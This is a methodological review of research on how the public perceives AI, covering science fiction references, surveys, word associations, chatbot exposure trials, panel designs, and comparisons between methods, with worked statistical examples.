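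Few people mention fiction when they define AI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who explained how they would describe AI to a friend, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*.

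The survey then presented eight short narratives about AI and asked whether people had heard each one in the media or in conversation, and how likely it was to come true. These were the four best known:

| Narrative | Had heard it | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% |
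| AI strengthens the military | 30% | 42% |

No more than 20% had heard any one of the other four, and no more than 19% thought any one of them likely. Hearing a story may make it seem more likely, but people may also hear more about things that are likely. Familiarity doesn't explain the order within the table, since fewer people had heard about stronger armies than about computers overpowering us, yet more thought it likely. The survey didn't ask whether people had heard a narrative in a film or in the news. Because everyone read all eight narratives, the survey can't test anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

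Fiction comes up much more in long interviews. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying a technical subject. Fifty referred to science fiction without being prompted. This is compatible with the British figure of 14 in 622 because the tasks were so different. The British respondents wrote a short description, while the students talked for 30 to 60 minutes and had to imagine a very negative future several decades away, for which films offer plenty of material.

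Some people referred to science fiction even though they didn't like it. Forty-five of the students did not like it, and one said that *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven still referred to it.

Vicsek and Pinter asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they expected. Students described bad futures vividly, but their descriptions of good futures were often brief and close to the present, with robots that cook and wash the dishes. Most did not expect the bad futures to happen as films show them. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and the rest typically saw it as an exaggeration of real problems. Students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away.

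One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided on reflection that the future would not be like those films. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's account, in which people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, usually too little. But the study had no comparison group that started from something else, so we can't tell whether the films affected her final judgment.

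### What a film reference can mean

If an interviewee says that her bank's AI agent is "like *The Terminator*", she may believe that such machines will attack people, or she may be joking. She may also be using the title as shorthand for a machine that nobody can stop, or she may have no other words for a machine that acts by itself.

Research on other technologies has found all of these uses. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) analysed how 133 people in 20 British focus groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, cloning and stem cell research, and nanotechnology. Together, participants named more than 40 books and films.

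Only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and assumed that a human clone would, as in films, be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. Elsewhere, a woman used fiction to dismiss a fear when she laughed at the phrase "Frankenstein foods" because it made her picture monster carrots chasing people down the street.

Others used "Frankenstein" as shorthand for scientists who tamper with nature. About a third of the Budapest students used films in the same way. When an interviewer asked one of them to imagine a distant negative future, she replied, "Like the Matrix!" Fiction was often the first thing people could recall about nanotechnology, and several knew of it only from the tiny robots in *Star Trek* and other series.

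Counting these references would have been a poor way to measure fear. Nanotechnology had the strongest links to fiction but worried the groups least, whereas GM crops had the weakest links and worried them most. When people defended a fear, they cited real events, such as the harm caused by the drug thalidomide. Three technologies are too few to show that fiction reassures people, but they do show that more references don't always mean more fear.

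People have no direct experience of superintelligence, just as they had none of nanotechnology in 2008. They are therefore especially likely to have only film references for describing it, and researchers should be slow to treat those references as predictions.

### Does fiction change views?

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in an experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2018. They describe it on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards.

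Neither reminding people of science fiction films nor calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" had a significant overall effect on opposition to the weapons. In a separate article, Carpenter reports that the label also made no difference to support for a campaign to ban them. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the heaviest viewers opposed them more strongly still if they were asked about the films first.

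The experiment varied a reminder of films people had already seen, so it can't show what watching the films does. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in the percentage who oppose the weapons is about 6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The result for heavy viewers is less certain. If they made up a fifth of the sample, each half would contain only about 100 of them, and the margin would be about 14 points.

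The link between viewing and opposition may also arise because people who already worry about dangerous machines choose to watch films about them. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found in a national survey that science fiction viewing predicted attitudes to AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), but a survey of this kind can't rule out that explanation either.

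Experiments that show people a film provide better evidence. In one, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards than those who watched a different film. This supports Moscovici's idea of anchoring, because the story helped people make sense of something unfamiliar, though their understanding could still be wrong.

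In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one story about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics. All the stories increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The story that increased concern the most was about a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one about a hypothetical event. That doesn't show that invented stories raise concern more than true ones, because a nerve agent is also more frightening than a deepfake.

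People's own reports of whether fiction affects them are less reliable. OpenAI's company newsletter *R2 or T2?* reports a poll of 1,000 US adults about AI in popular culture. In the poll, 42% said that what they saw did not affect their outlook on real AI, 29% said it made them more optimistic and 28% more pessimistic. The Budapest students who denied any influence and then cited films are a reason to doubt the 42%, although people can cite a film without being influenced by it. The poll also found that 54% thought AI as shown in films and television was already happening or would happen in time. That answer is ambiguous, because respondents could have been thinking of a talking assistant or a war with machines.

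### How each method lets fiction in

Free association tends to bring up fiction because people's first thoughts are often images, but the word "robot" alone doesn't show whether the image came from a film. The robot group in the metaphor study has the same problem. Asking people to explain each word, as the Greek study did, helps if the researchers also count explicit references to fiction separately from other mentions of robots.

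In a mental model interview, the interviewer can ask what a reference to fiction means. If a student says "Like the Matrix!" and the interviewer only nods, the recording doesn't show how the student pictures AI. Questions about the worst possible future also invite dramatic answers, so it is important to ask separately what people expect to happen.

Attitude surveys mostly hide the influence of fiction. A respondent who is "very concerned" about AI because of a film gives the same answer as one who is very concerned because she has just lost her job. Changing the order of the questions, as Young and Carpenter did, can show whether thinking about films changes the answers.

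In conjoint and vignette experiments, researchers often write the fiction themselves. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, use the name "science fiction science" for experiments that place people in controlled versions of a future technology. They acknowledge serious threats to the validity of such experiments. One is that participants may fill gaps in a description with characters they know. Corion, the invented assistant that enjoys a cool breeze, could easily remind someone of a film. Pauketat and colleagues asked participants how often they encountered stories about AI, and the average in their second experiment was 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 5. Comparing people with high and low scores would show whether Corion's feelings had a different effect on those who encountered such stories more often.

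Participants in a Deliberative Poll can bring up fiction during the discussion, but the ratings don't record it. The briefing for the 2023 forum was 50 pages long, so participants who read it had other ways to talk about chatbots. The person who cited *Her* was therefore probably using it as an example, not because they lacked other words.

### Separating the explanations

A follow-up question would help to show what Ines means by "like *The Terminator*". The interviewer could ask what she had in mind, and how likely she thinks it is that the events of the film will happen:

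| What she means | What she had in mind | Chance of the film's events |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | "Machines like this will turn on us" | High |
| A joke | "Nothing, it's only a banking app" | Very low |
| Shorthand | "Nobody can stop it once it starts paying" | Low, though she may expect people to lose control in other ways |
| Her only vocabulary | "I don't know what else to call it" | Unsure |

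To find out whether films change views, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film in which an AI escapes control, a film in which an AI helps people, or an equally tense film without AI. Two weeks later, participants would give three words for "superintelligence", explain them, estimate some risks and choose between policies. If the first film added "Terminator" to the lists but changed nothing else, it would have given participants a word without changing their beliefs. Researchers should measure several outcomes, because *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction that found effects on some political attitudes and not others.

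A fourth group could read alarming articles about AI, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), to check that the study can detect a change at all. Half of each group could answer questions about science fiction before giving their associations, and half afterwards, which would show whether a reminder alone is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need

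n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people in each group, or about 1,570 in total. Detecting effects that occur only among science fiction fans would take many more.

A separate experiment could distinguish the two meanings of anchoring. Researchers would give two groups the same short story about a robot uprising, set in 2035 for one and 2095 for the other, while a third group read nothing. Everyone would then say what kind of thing a superintelligence is and when they expect one to exist. If the 2035 group gave earlier dates than the 2095 group, the story's date would have shifted their judgments towards it, as the wheel of fortune did. If the two groups gave the same dates but called a superintelligence a robot more often than the third group did, the story would have supplied a category without shifting their dates towards its own.

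## How representations change with exposure

Ines's idea of AI might change because she uses the bank's agent for a month, because she watches an advertisement that calls it a friend, or because she lives through two years in which everyone around her starts talking to chatbots. Researchers can study the effects of use and messages by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or watch a video, but they can't assign people to live through a period such as 2023. Instead, they ask the same question at different times, either of new people each time (repeated cross-sections) or of the same people (a panel study). A period brings use, messages and much else at once, so a change over time doesn't show which of them caused it.

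### Why an average moves

Suppose that 50% of a bank's customers call AI dangerous one year and 44% do the next. Three different things could produce that drop. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| What changed | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people. In both years, 40% of customers under 40 and 60% of older ones call AI dangerous | Half the sample is under 40, which gives 50% | 80% of the sample is under 40, which gives 44% |
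| Individuals' views | 500 of 1,000 call AI dangerous | 110 of them stop and 50 others start, which leaves 440 |
| What "AI" brings to mind. In both years, 70% think robots dangerous and 30% think chatbots dangerous | Half picture a robot, which gives 50% | 35% picture a robot, which gives 44% |

Repeated cross-sections give only the two percentages, 50% and 44%. Comparing customers of the same age would reveal a change in the customer mix. A panel avoids that problem because the same people answer twice. It also shows that 160 people changed their answers, for a net change of 60. But a panel would count customers who switched from picturing robots to picturing chatbots as having changed their minds, even though their views of robots and of chatbots stayed the same.

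Researchers can ask people what they understood "AI" to mean, or give them a definition. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the last of six surveys of the same Americans, defines "AI" for participants as systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Siri and Alexa. Participants are then unlikely to answer about robots, but the survey can't show whether people have stopped thinking of robots when they hear "AI".

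Panels also measure change more precisely. If n people answer each time, the 95% margin of error on the change is

margin = 1.96 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers (50 points for a yes/no question that splits people evenly) and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. The margin is 4.4 points with 1,000 new people each time, when ρ is zero, and 2.8 points with the same 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.6.

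Dropout weakens panel studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and about a year later 439 of them (37%) answered again. If, for example, 60% of those who returned thought their chatbot had feelings, the figure for the original group could be anywhere from 22% (if none of the missing people thought so) to 85% (if all of them did). The researchers used a standard correction that models who returns, which narrows the range only if the model is right. They also kept the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, whom a survey of current users would have missed.

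Studies described as "longitudinal" can use different designs. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) uses the term for its university survey of 2024 to 2026, but the design includes repeated cross-sections, so differences between years may partly reflect differences between the students sampled.

### German pupils before and after ChatGPT

The study of German pupils' word associations is a repeated cross-section. Between September 2021 and January 2022, researchers asked 526 pupils for three things they associated with "artificial intelligence". In May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they asked another 310.

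| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who wrote "robot" | 55% | 41% |
| Pupils who wrote "computer" | 25% | 18% |
| Pupils who wrote "ChatGPT" | almost none | 39% |
| Share of answers about technology in general | 60% | 40% |
| Share of answers about assistants such as Siri | 17% | 35% |
| Share of answers about the future | 9% | 5% |
| Average age | 15.6 | 13.9 |

*Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* concludes that pupils moved from an abstract, futuristic idea of AI to one based on products they use. The rise in mentions of "ChatGPT" is beyond doubt, since the earlier group answered before it was released. (The published figures imply that one pupil in that group named it, but the researchers merged close synonyms, so the pupil may have written something like "chatbot".) The paper's further claim that ChatGPT has "irrevocably altered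 the public perception of AI" is too strong for a study of two groups of schoolchildren, the second questioned within a year of the release.

The fall in "robot" answers is harder to explain. "ChatGPT" doesn't seem to have pushed "robot" out of pupils' three answers. In the later group, 17% wrote both words, which is about four in ten of those who wrote "ChatGPT". The share who wrote "robot" was about the same among those who didn't write "ChatGPT". Something else must have made the later group less likely to think of robots, possibly because they were almost two years younger. Comparing only the 14-year-olds from each round would test this.

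Of the 41 most common words, 24 showed no significant change. The effect for "ChatGPT" was strong (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the declines of words such as "robot" and "machine" were weak (0.09 to 0.14). Positive and negative words both doubled in share but remained rare, so the pupils had learned a new example of AI without clearly coming to like AI more or less.

### What polls and panels show about the same years

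Trends in repeated polls of adults can reverse. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who said that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Comparing only 2023 and 2025 would suggest that people were getting used to AI, while comparing only 2023 and 2026 would suggest almost no change.

Worry about AI also grew even as more people came to see it as useful. Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, against 52% in 2026. Yet Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that the share who think AI can save time at work had risen from 55% in August 2023 to 67%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that personal use rose at every level of education between April and November 2025. These polls can't show that use caused either trend, because people choose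 whether to use AI, and those who already think it useful are more likely to start.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Between the first and last surveys, their average positive attitude to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their average negative attitude from 3.45 to 3.17, while they rated themselves as more dependent on it. Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited would miss this pattern because it only compares the two feelings, and both weakened. Negative attitudes rose slightly between the first two surveys, then fell sharply. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of other changes over the same period.

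### Videos that present AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

Experiments that randomly assign people to messages avoid the problem that different people choose different messages. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data, but differed in one section. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks it suits, and the companion video presented it as a social partner with intentions. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can explain a complex thing by its mechanism, its purpose,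 or its beliefs and intentions.

Participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point, but even its viewers mostly denied that models have emotional capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Some may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

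Viewers of the companion video saw more of a mind in AI than viewers of the tool video did, but they trusted language models' output less (4.31 against 4.77). *From tools to thieves* found that people who chose warmer metaphors also trusted AI more, but it did not assign metaphors at random, so the metaphors may not have caused the difference in trust.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect. Overall, cognitive ratings fell from an average of 5.58 to 5.22, while emotional ratings stayed at about 2.2. The researchers suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. But they had also changed how they selected participants, screening by self-rated knowledge of AI in 2024 and by how often people used language models in 2025. The comparison between years is a repeated cross-section,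 like the German one, so randomly assigning people to videos within each year does not rule out differences between the samples as an explanation.

The second experiment also tested behaviour. Participants read replies from an invented assistant called Theta and answered eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall (agreement ranged from 74% for the tool video to 77% for the companion video). When Theta contradicted itself, agreement fell from 85% to 62% on average, and from 87% to 57% among viewers of the machine video. Thinking of AI as a machine seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, but it didn't help them spot false replies that were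 consistent. Agreement didn't depend reliably on whether Theta was right, whichever video participants had watched.

Half the participants rated the capacities before working with Theta and half rated them after. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83), and viewers of the tool video showed the same pattern. The emotional ratings didn't change. This suggests that working with an unreliable assistant makes people think it is less competent but doesn't change their view of its feelings. The evidence is weak, because the difference across all four groups was not significant.

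### Teaching people how a system works

Whereas the companion video changed how much of a mind people saw in AI, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tried to change people's mental models. They described an AI writing assistant to 48 people who knew little about such tools. Half learned only how to use it. The other half also learned that a language model produces the suggestions, that the system filters them, and how the text already written affects them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

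People who received the longer explanation answered more questions about the mechanism correctly. The explanation didn't change how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, but their letters contained more mistakes, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

This explanation is possible but far from established. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations. The researchers compared the groups on about 14 main outcomes. If the longer explanation had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one significant result. People who heard the longer explanation also found the assistant easier to use, but that result was not significant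 after correction for multiple tests. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew the mechanism and 22% of those accepted by the others. The safer conclusion is that a better mental model didn't help people catch errors. A warning next to each new account number might help Ines more than learning how the agent reads invoices.

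### A month of conversations

Trials that assign people to use a chatbot for weeks test more than a first impression. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the numbers the model computes as it writes to control how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

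At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions differed from those with the colder ones as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

- They saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points.
- They said AI assistants seem more conscious, by 11.0 points.
- They believed more strongly that AI assistants really are conscious, by 4.9 points.

Most participants still thought that AI isn't truly conscious. Going by the last two results, a question about how AI "seems" would give more than twice the effect of a question about what it is, so wording matters when measuring beliefs about machine minds. The half-point effect in the video experiment is about 9% of its scale, so a five-minute video and a month of conversation had effects of roughly the same size, although the questions differed.

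The trial compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it does not show whether using a chatbot makes people more inclined to believe in AI consciousness than not using one. For example, if the warm group scored 5 points higher than the cold group, warm chatbots might have raised belief by 5 points, or cold chatbots might have lowered it by 5.

A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in a single session, and the warmer versions had no significant effect on their belief that AI is conscious (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues infer that the belief takes repeated contact to form. But they asked this group about consciousness roughly a month after the session, whereas they asked the daily users on their last day, so one conversation may have had an effect that wore off.

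Some reactions weakened as people kept using the chatbot. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Participants' views of the chatbot as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week.

A smaller trial suggests that wanting company or support from a chatbot affects how much of a mind people see in it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and 155 finished. People who said on the first day that they wanted company or support attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness had almost no correlation with these attributions (0.03). Three weeks with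 Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. The word-game players also attributed some mental states to their games, which suggests that the questionnaire itself produces part of any such score.

Findings conflict on whether people come to see chatbots as more competent with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users' ratings of competence and usefulness rose from one session to the next. This happened in every condition, whether or not the chatbot was personalised, so the rise might reflect users learning to use the chatbot or becoming accustomed to the questions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of helpfulness stayed level overall and fell among people who discussed emotional problems.

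A single conversation may do little to change attitudes to AI. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports that one counselling chat had no significant effect on general attitudes, whether participants believed the counsellor was a person or an AI. With 55 people in each group, the results rule out a large shift but not a change of up to about a quarter of a point.

Nobody in these trials used an agent that could spend money or open files, so the bank can't infer from the results whether a month with its agent would make Ines more or less afraid of it. The results also don't show how long a changed belief lasts after exposure ends. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again four weeks later and asked about their social lives and continued use, but not about Replika's mind.

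### Asking the same person twice

Asking a question can change the answer to it later. If a survey asks Ines in March whether her agent knows what it is doing, she may wonder about this every time it pays a bill, and her answer in April will partly reflect the March survey. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only half of each group beforehand, an arrangement known as a Solomon four-group design. The invented scores below show how aware people think the agent is, from 0 to 100, after a month:

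| | Asked beforehand | Not asked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Used the agent | 42 | 36 |
| Did not use it | 33 | 30 |

The early question alone adds 3 points (33 − 30). Using the agent adds 6 points among people who were not asked beforehand and 9 among those who were. A study that questioned everyone twice would find a 9-point effect and overstate the effect on ordinary customers by half. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about consciousness only at the end. They could do so because they assigned participants at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average.

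Changing a survey's wording between rounds also makes changes in the scores harder to interpret. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a US state transport department before and after eight weeks with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The first questionnaire asked what they expected and the second what they had experienced. This change was reasonable, but a lower score in the second round may mean that employees were disappointed, or only that people rate their hopes more generously than their experiences.

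Free association is probably the easiest method to repeat with the same people, because the cue contains so little information. They may remember their own words, so it is sensible to wait some months between rounds. Attitude questions give people more ideas, and people may try to be consistent with their earlier answers, so a panel should include a fresh sample in each round for comparison. In a conjoint experiment, new random pairs prevent people from copying old choices, but people can still keep preferences they formed while choosing, as some respondents in the seven-country study seem to have done.

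Mental model interviews are the hardest to repeat. The more specific questions teach people things, so Ines's second interview would partly reflect what she learned from the first. Researchers could ask her only the opening question again, or interview different people before and after the exposure. A Deliberative Poll is designed to change its participants, so a second poll on the same subject needs new ones. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a less intrusive measure, in which people read articles about AI and then describe an AI system in their own words. Researchers can look for language that portrays the system as human-like without asking anyone whether a machine has a mind.

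## Studies that compare methods directly

Two methods can give different results because they measure different things, or only because separate teams used them on different people at different times. To find out which, researchers have to apply both methods to the same topic, and preferably to the same people. Few researchers do this. One reason may be that their choice of method depends largely on the habits of their field, as the review of 88 mental model studies found.

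### Ratings and word associations for 1,004 risks

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested which kinds of data best predict how risky people think something is. They listed 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI, and recruited two groups on Prolific. In the first group, 1,506 people each judged how risky or safe 100 of the items were, on a scale from −100 to 100, which gave about 150 ratings per item. In the second, 2,360 people rated the items on nine scales from classic risk research, such as how much dread a thing causes, how fatal it is and whether people can control it. The researchers call the resulting data set the Basel Risk Norms.

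They took free associations from Small World of Words and turned them into embeddings. They also used embeddings that developers had built from large collections of text. For each kind of data, a statistical model learned from 90% of the items how the data related to the average risk ratings, then predicted the ratings of the remaining 10%:

| Data used for the prediction | Differences in perceived risk explained |
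|---|---|
| Nine rating scales | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| Best text embedding | 71.9% |
| Free associations and text | 79.4% |
| Rating scales and free associations | 91.0% |

Ratings and associations therefore overlap a great deal. Adding associations to the scales explained another 9.2 points (91.0 − 81.8), and adding the scales to the associations explained another 16.1 (91.0 − 74.9). Either source could explain the remaining 65.7 points. According to Hussain and colleagues, the associations and text mainly added information about emotion and word frequency, which the nine scales had partly missed.

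The scales had an advantage because some of them are close in meaning to the risk ratings they predict. If one group rates a thing as fatal and dreadful, another group will almost certainly rate it as risky. Nobody asked the Small World of Words volunteers about risk, which makes the 74.9% more impressive.

This seems to conflict with Wulff and Mata's earlier study, in which people's associations with "risk" explained only about 2.5% of the differences in their willingness to take risks. But that study predicted individuals, while the Basel study predicted averages, in which individual quirks cancel out. Quirks limit how strongly any two measurements can correlate:

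r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If both measure exactly the same thing (r_true = 1) but each has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.3, so one measurement explains 9% of the differences in the other. That is well above 2.5%, so noise may not be the whole explanation. What "risk" brings to mind also differs from how willing someone is to take one. If a single person's rating of an item has a reliability of 0.3, the average of 150 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.98, and noise barely limits the correlation.

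Free associations could therefore help predict whether the public will find AI agents riskier than online banking, but not whether Ines will. Even for the public, the 91% describes the fit across all 1,004 items, and the prediction for a single item such as AI could be fairly inaccurate. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, and the German pupils' word lists suggest that associations with AI have changed since then.

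The main advantage of embeddings is that they cover more words than human ratings do. Hussain and colleagues found that only about 16% of 15,031 BBC headlines contained three or more words that people had rated, whereas the embeddings covered at least three words in every headline. Researchers could use embeddings to estimate how risky a new technology sounds before anyone runs a survey.

### Asking respondents what they had in mind

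*Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys, one about AI at work and one about AI in daily life, that combined open and closed questions about how people define AI. Workers emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public connected AI with various everyday technologies. Polls on "AI at work" and "AI in daily life" may therefore concern quite different things. However, the two surveys questioned different people, which may explain some of the contrast. Randomly assigning people from one sample to answer about either work or daily life would show how much of the contrast comes from the setting.

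People who trusted AI more also wrote more positive definitions of it, so a definition evidently contains some of the person's attitude as well as a description. *From tools to thieves* found a similar link between trust and metaphors.

Researchers can also combine open and closed questions by probing, which means asking people what they were thinking of when they answered. Landesvatter (2024), in *Methods for the Classification of Data from Open-Ended Questions in Surveys*, used probing with standard questions about trust in other people. In July 2021, 1,500 Americans said how much they trusted "most people", people they meet for the first time, and a total stranger. After each answer, they described who had come to mind.

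Researchers use these questions to measure respondents' trust in people they don't know. Yet 31% of respondents thought of someone they knew when asked about "most people", as did 30% when asked about people they meet for the first time and 13% when asked about a total stranger. The true shares are probably a little higher, because the software that classified most of the answers found only 71% of those that human coders had marked as being about known people.

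Respondents who thought of someone they knew gave higher trust scores. On the "most people" question, the difference was 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost a third of respondents misread the question this way. If thinking of known people caused the whole difference, it raised the overall average by only about 0.02 (0.31 × 0.064).

Misreadings may matter more for AI. In the Second Raven survey, people who had considered only effects on individuals were twice as likely as people who had considered society to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. In both studies, though, people's attitudes may have shaped what they considered. People may also give a plausible answer to a probe without remembering what they had in mind.

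Making a question more specific doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Landesvatter also asked whether people would trust a stranger with particular things, such as keeping a secret or repaying a loan. Between 16% and 24% thought of someone they knew, compared with 13% for the general question about a stranger, though the increase was not statistically significant. People may have drawn on their own experience to imagine the situation. A question about AI agents that pay household bills could likewise make Ines think of her own bank's agent. That would be useful for a study of agents now in use, but not for one about agents in general.

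### What people say about a chatbot and how they treat it

Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, compared how people described chatbots with the messages they sent to them. In three workshops, 22 researchers who analyse interviews and similar material completed a survey about AI, then used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise invented interview transcripts. Afterwards, each chose a picture that represented AI and discussed it with the group.

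Participants' descriptions of AI often differed from how they treated the chatbot. One called AI "the car that I am driving" but told the chatbot "Excellent work!" Another compared learning to write prompts to learning to ride a bike, then asked the chatbot what would happen if the analysis took a different theoretical approach, as one might ask a colleague. Fourteen of the 22 mostly gave the chatbot orders or corrected it, but several of them also thanked or praised it. Gulay and colleagues call the gap between how people describe AI and how they interact with it "relational dissonance".

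In the chat logs, people who call AI a tool sometimes write to it politely, but it is less clear what the politeness means. "Excellent work!" may be a habit from emails to colleagues, or a practical way to tell the chatbot to continue in the same style. It doesn't show that the participant thinks the chatbot can appreciate praise. The workshop may also have encouraged such messages, since its recruitment poster gave its subject as human-AI relations and participants were told to work "in partnership with your AI". Researchers could give half the participants that instruction and tell the other half to "use the software", then ask everyone who thanked the chatbot why they did.

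### Volunteering a wish for control and agreeing with one

Open and closed questions can also give very different impressions of how much people want to supervise AI agents. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 US adults each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, health and personal finance. For each task, they chose how much of it an AI should do, from "none" to "the entire amount". Unless they chose "none", they then described in their own words how the AI should do it.

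In these descriptions, 66.2% of answers asked the AI to help or suggest things, and 48.0% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, with some answers counted in both groups. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide. But the students in *Assistant or Actor?* gave an average rating of 4.60 out of 5 when asked whether they preferred to approve important actions.

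The two results can both be right. In an open answer, people write what comes to mind first, which may not include supervision. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses descriptions of ideal AI behaviour by 1,500 people from 75 countries, treats such short answers as "top of mind" preferences, not complete lists. A rating question suggests the idea of approval, and some people agree with any reasonable suggestion.

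The 8.8% is also a share of answers, not of people. If all 289 participants had described all nine tasks, it would be about 229 of 2,601 answers. These could have come from 229 people (79%) who each mentioned control once, or from as few as 26 people (9%) who mentioned it every time. Someone who wants an agent to ask before it moves money but not before it finds a recipe would count in only one answer of nine. People who wanted no AI involvement in a task, and so presumably the most control, didn't get the open question for that task.

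The students had also just used a real agent, which had emailed a professor without showing them the message first. All 20 mentioned this as a risk. Their ratings of how much they wanted to approve the agent's actions averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. The task had told them to have the agent send the email, so they had in a sense authorised what they objected to. One student acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. A survey beforehand could hardly have captured that objection, because the students had not yet seen an agent carry out an instruction so directly.

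### Two questions across all five methods

All five methods have produced at least indirect evidence on whether people see AI as humanlike and whether they want to control what agents do. Among the surveys, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that in 2023 Americans generally did not think the average AI has intentions or the average robot is conscious. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people in its international survey were cautious about letting AI act independently for them.

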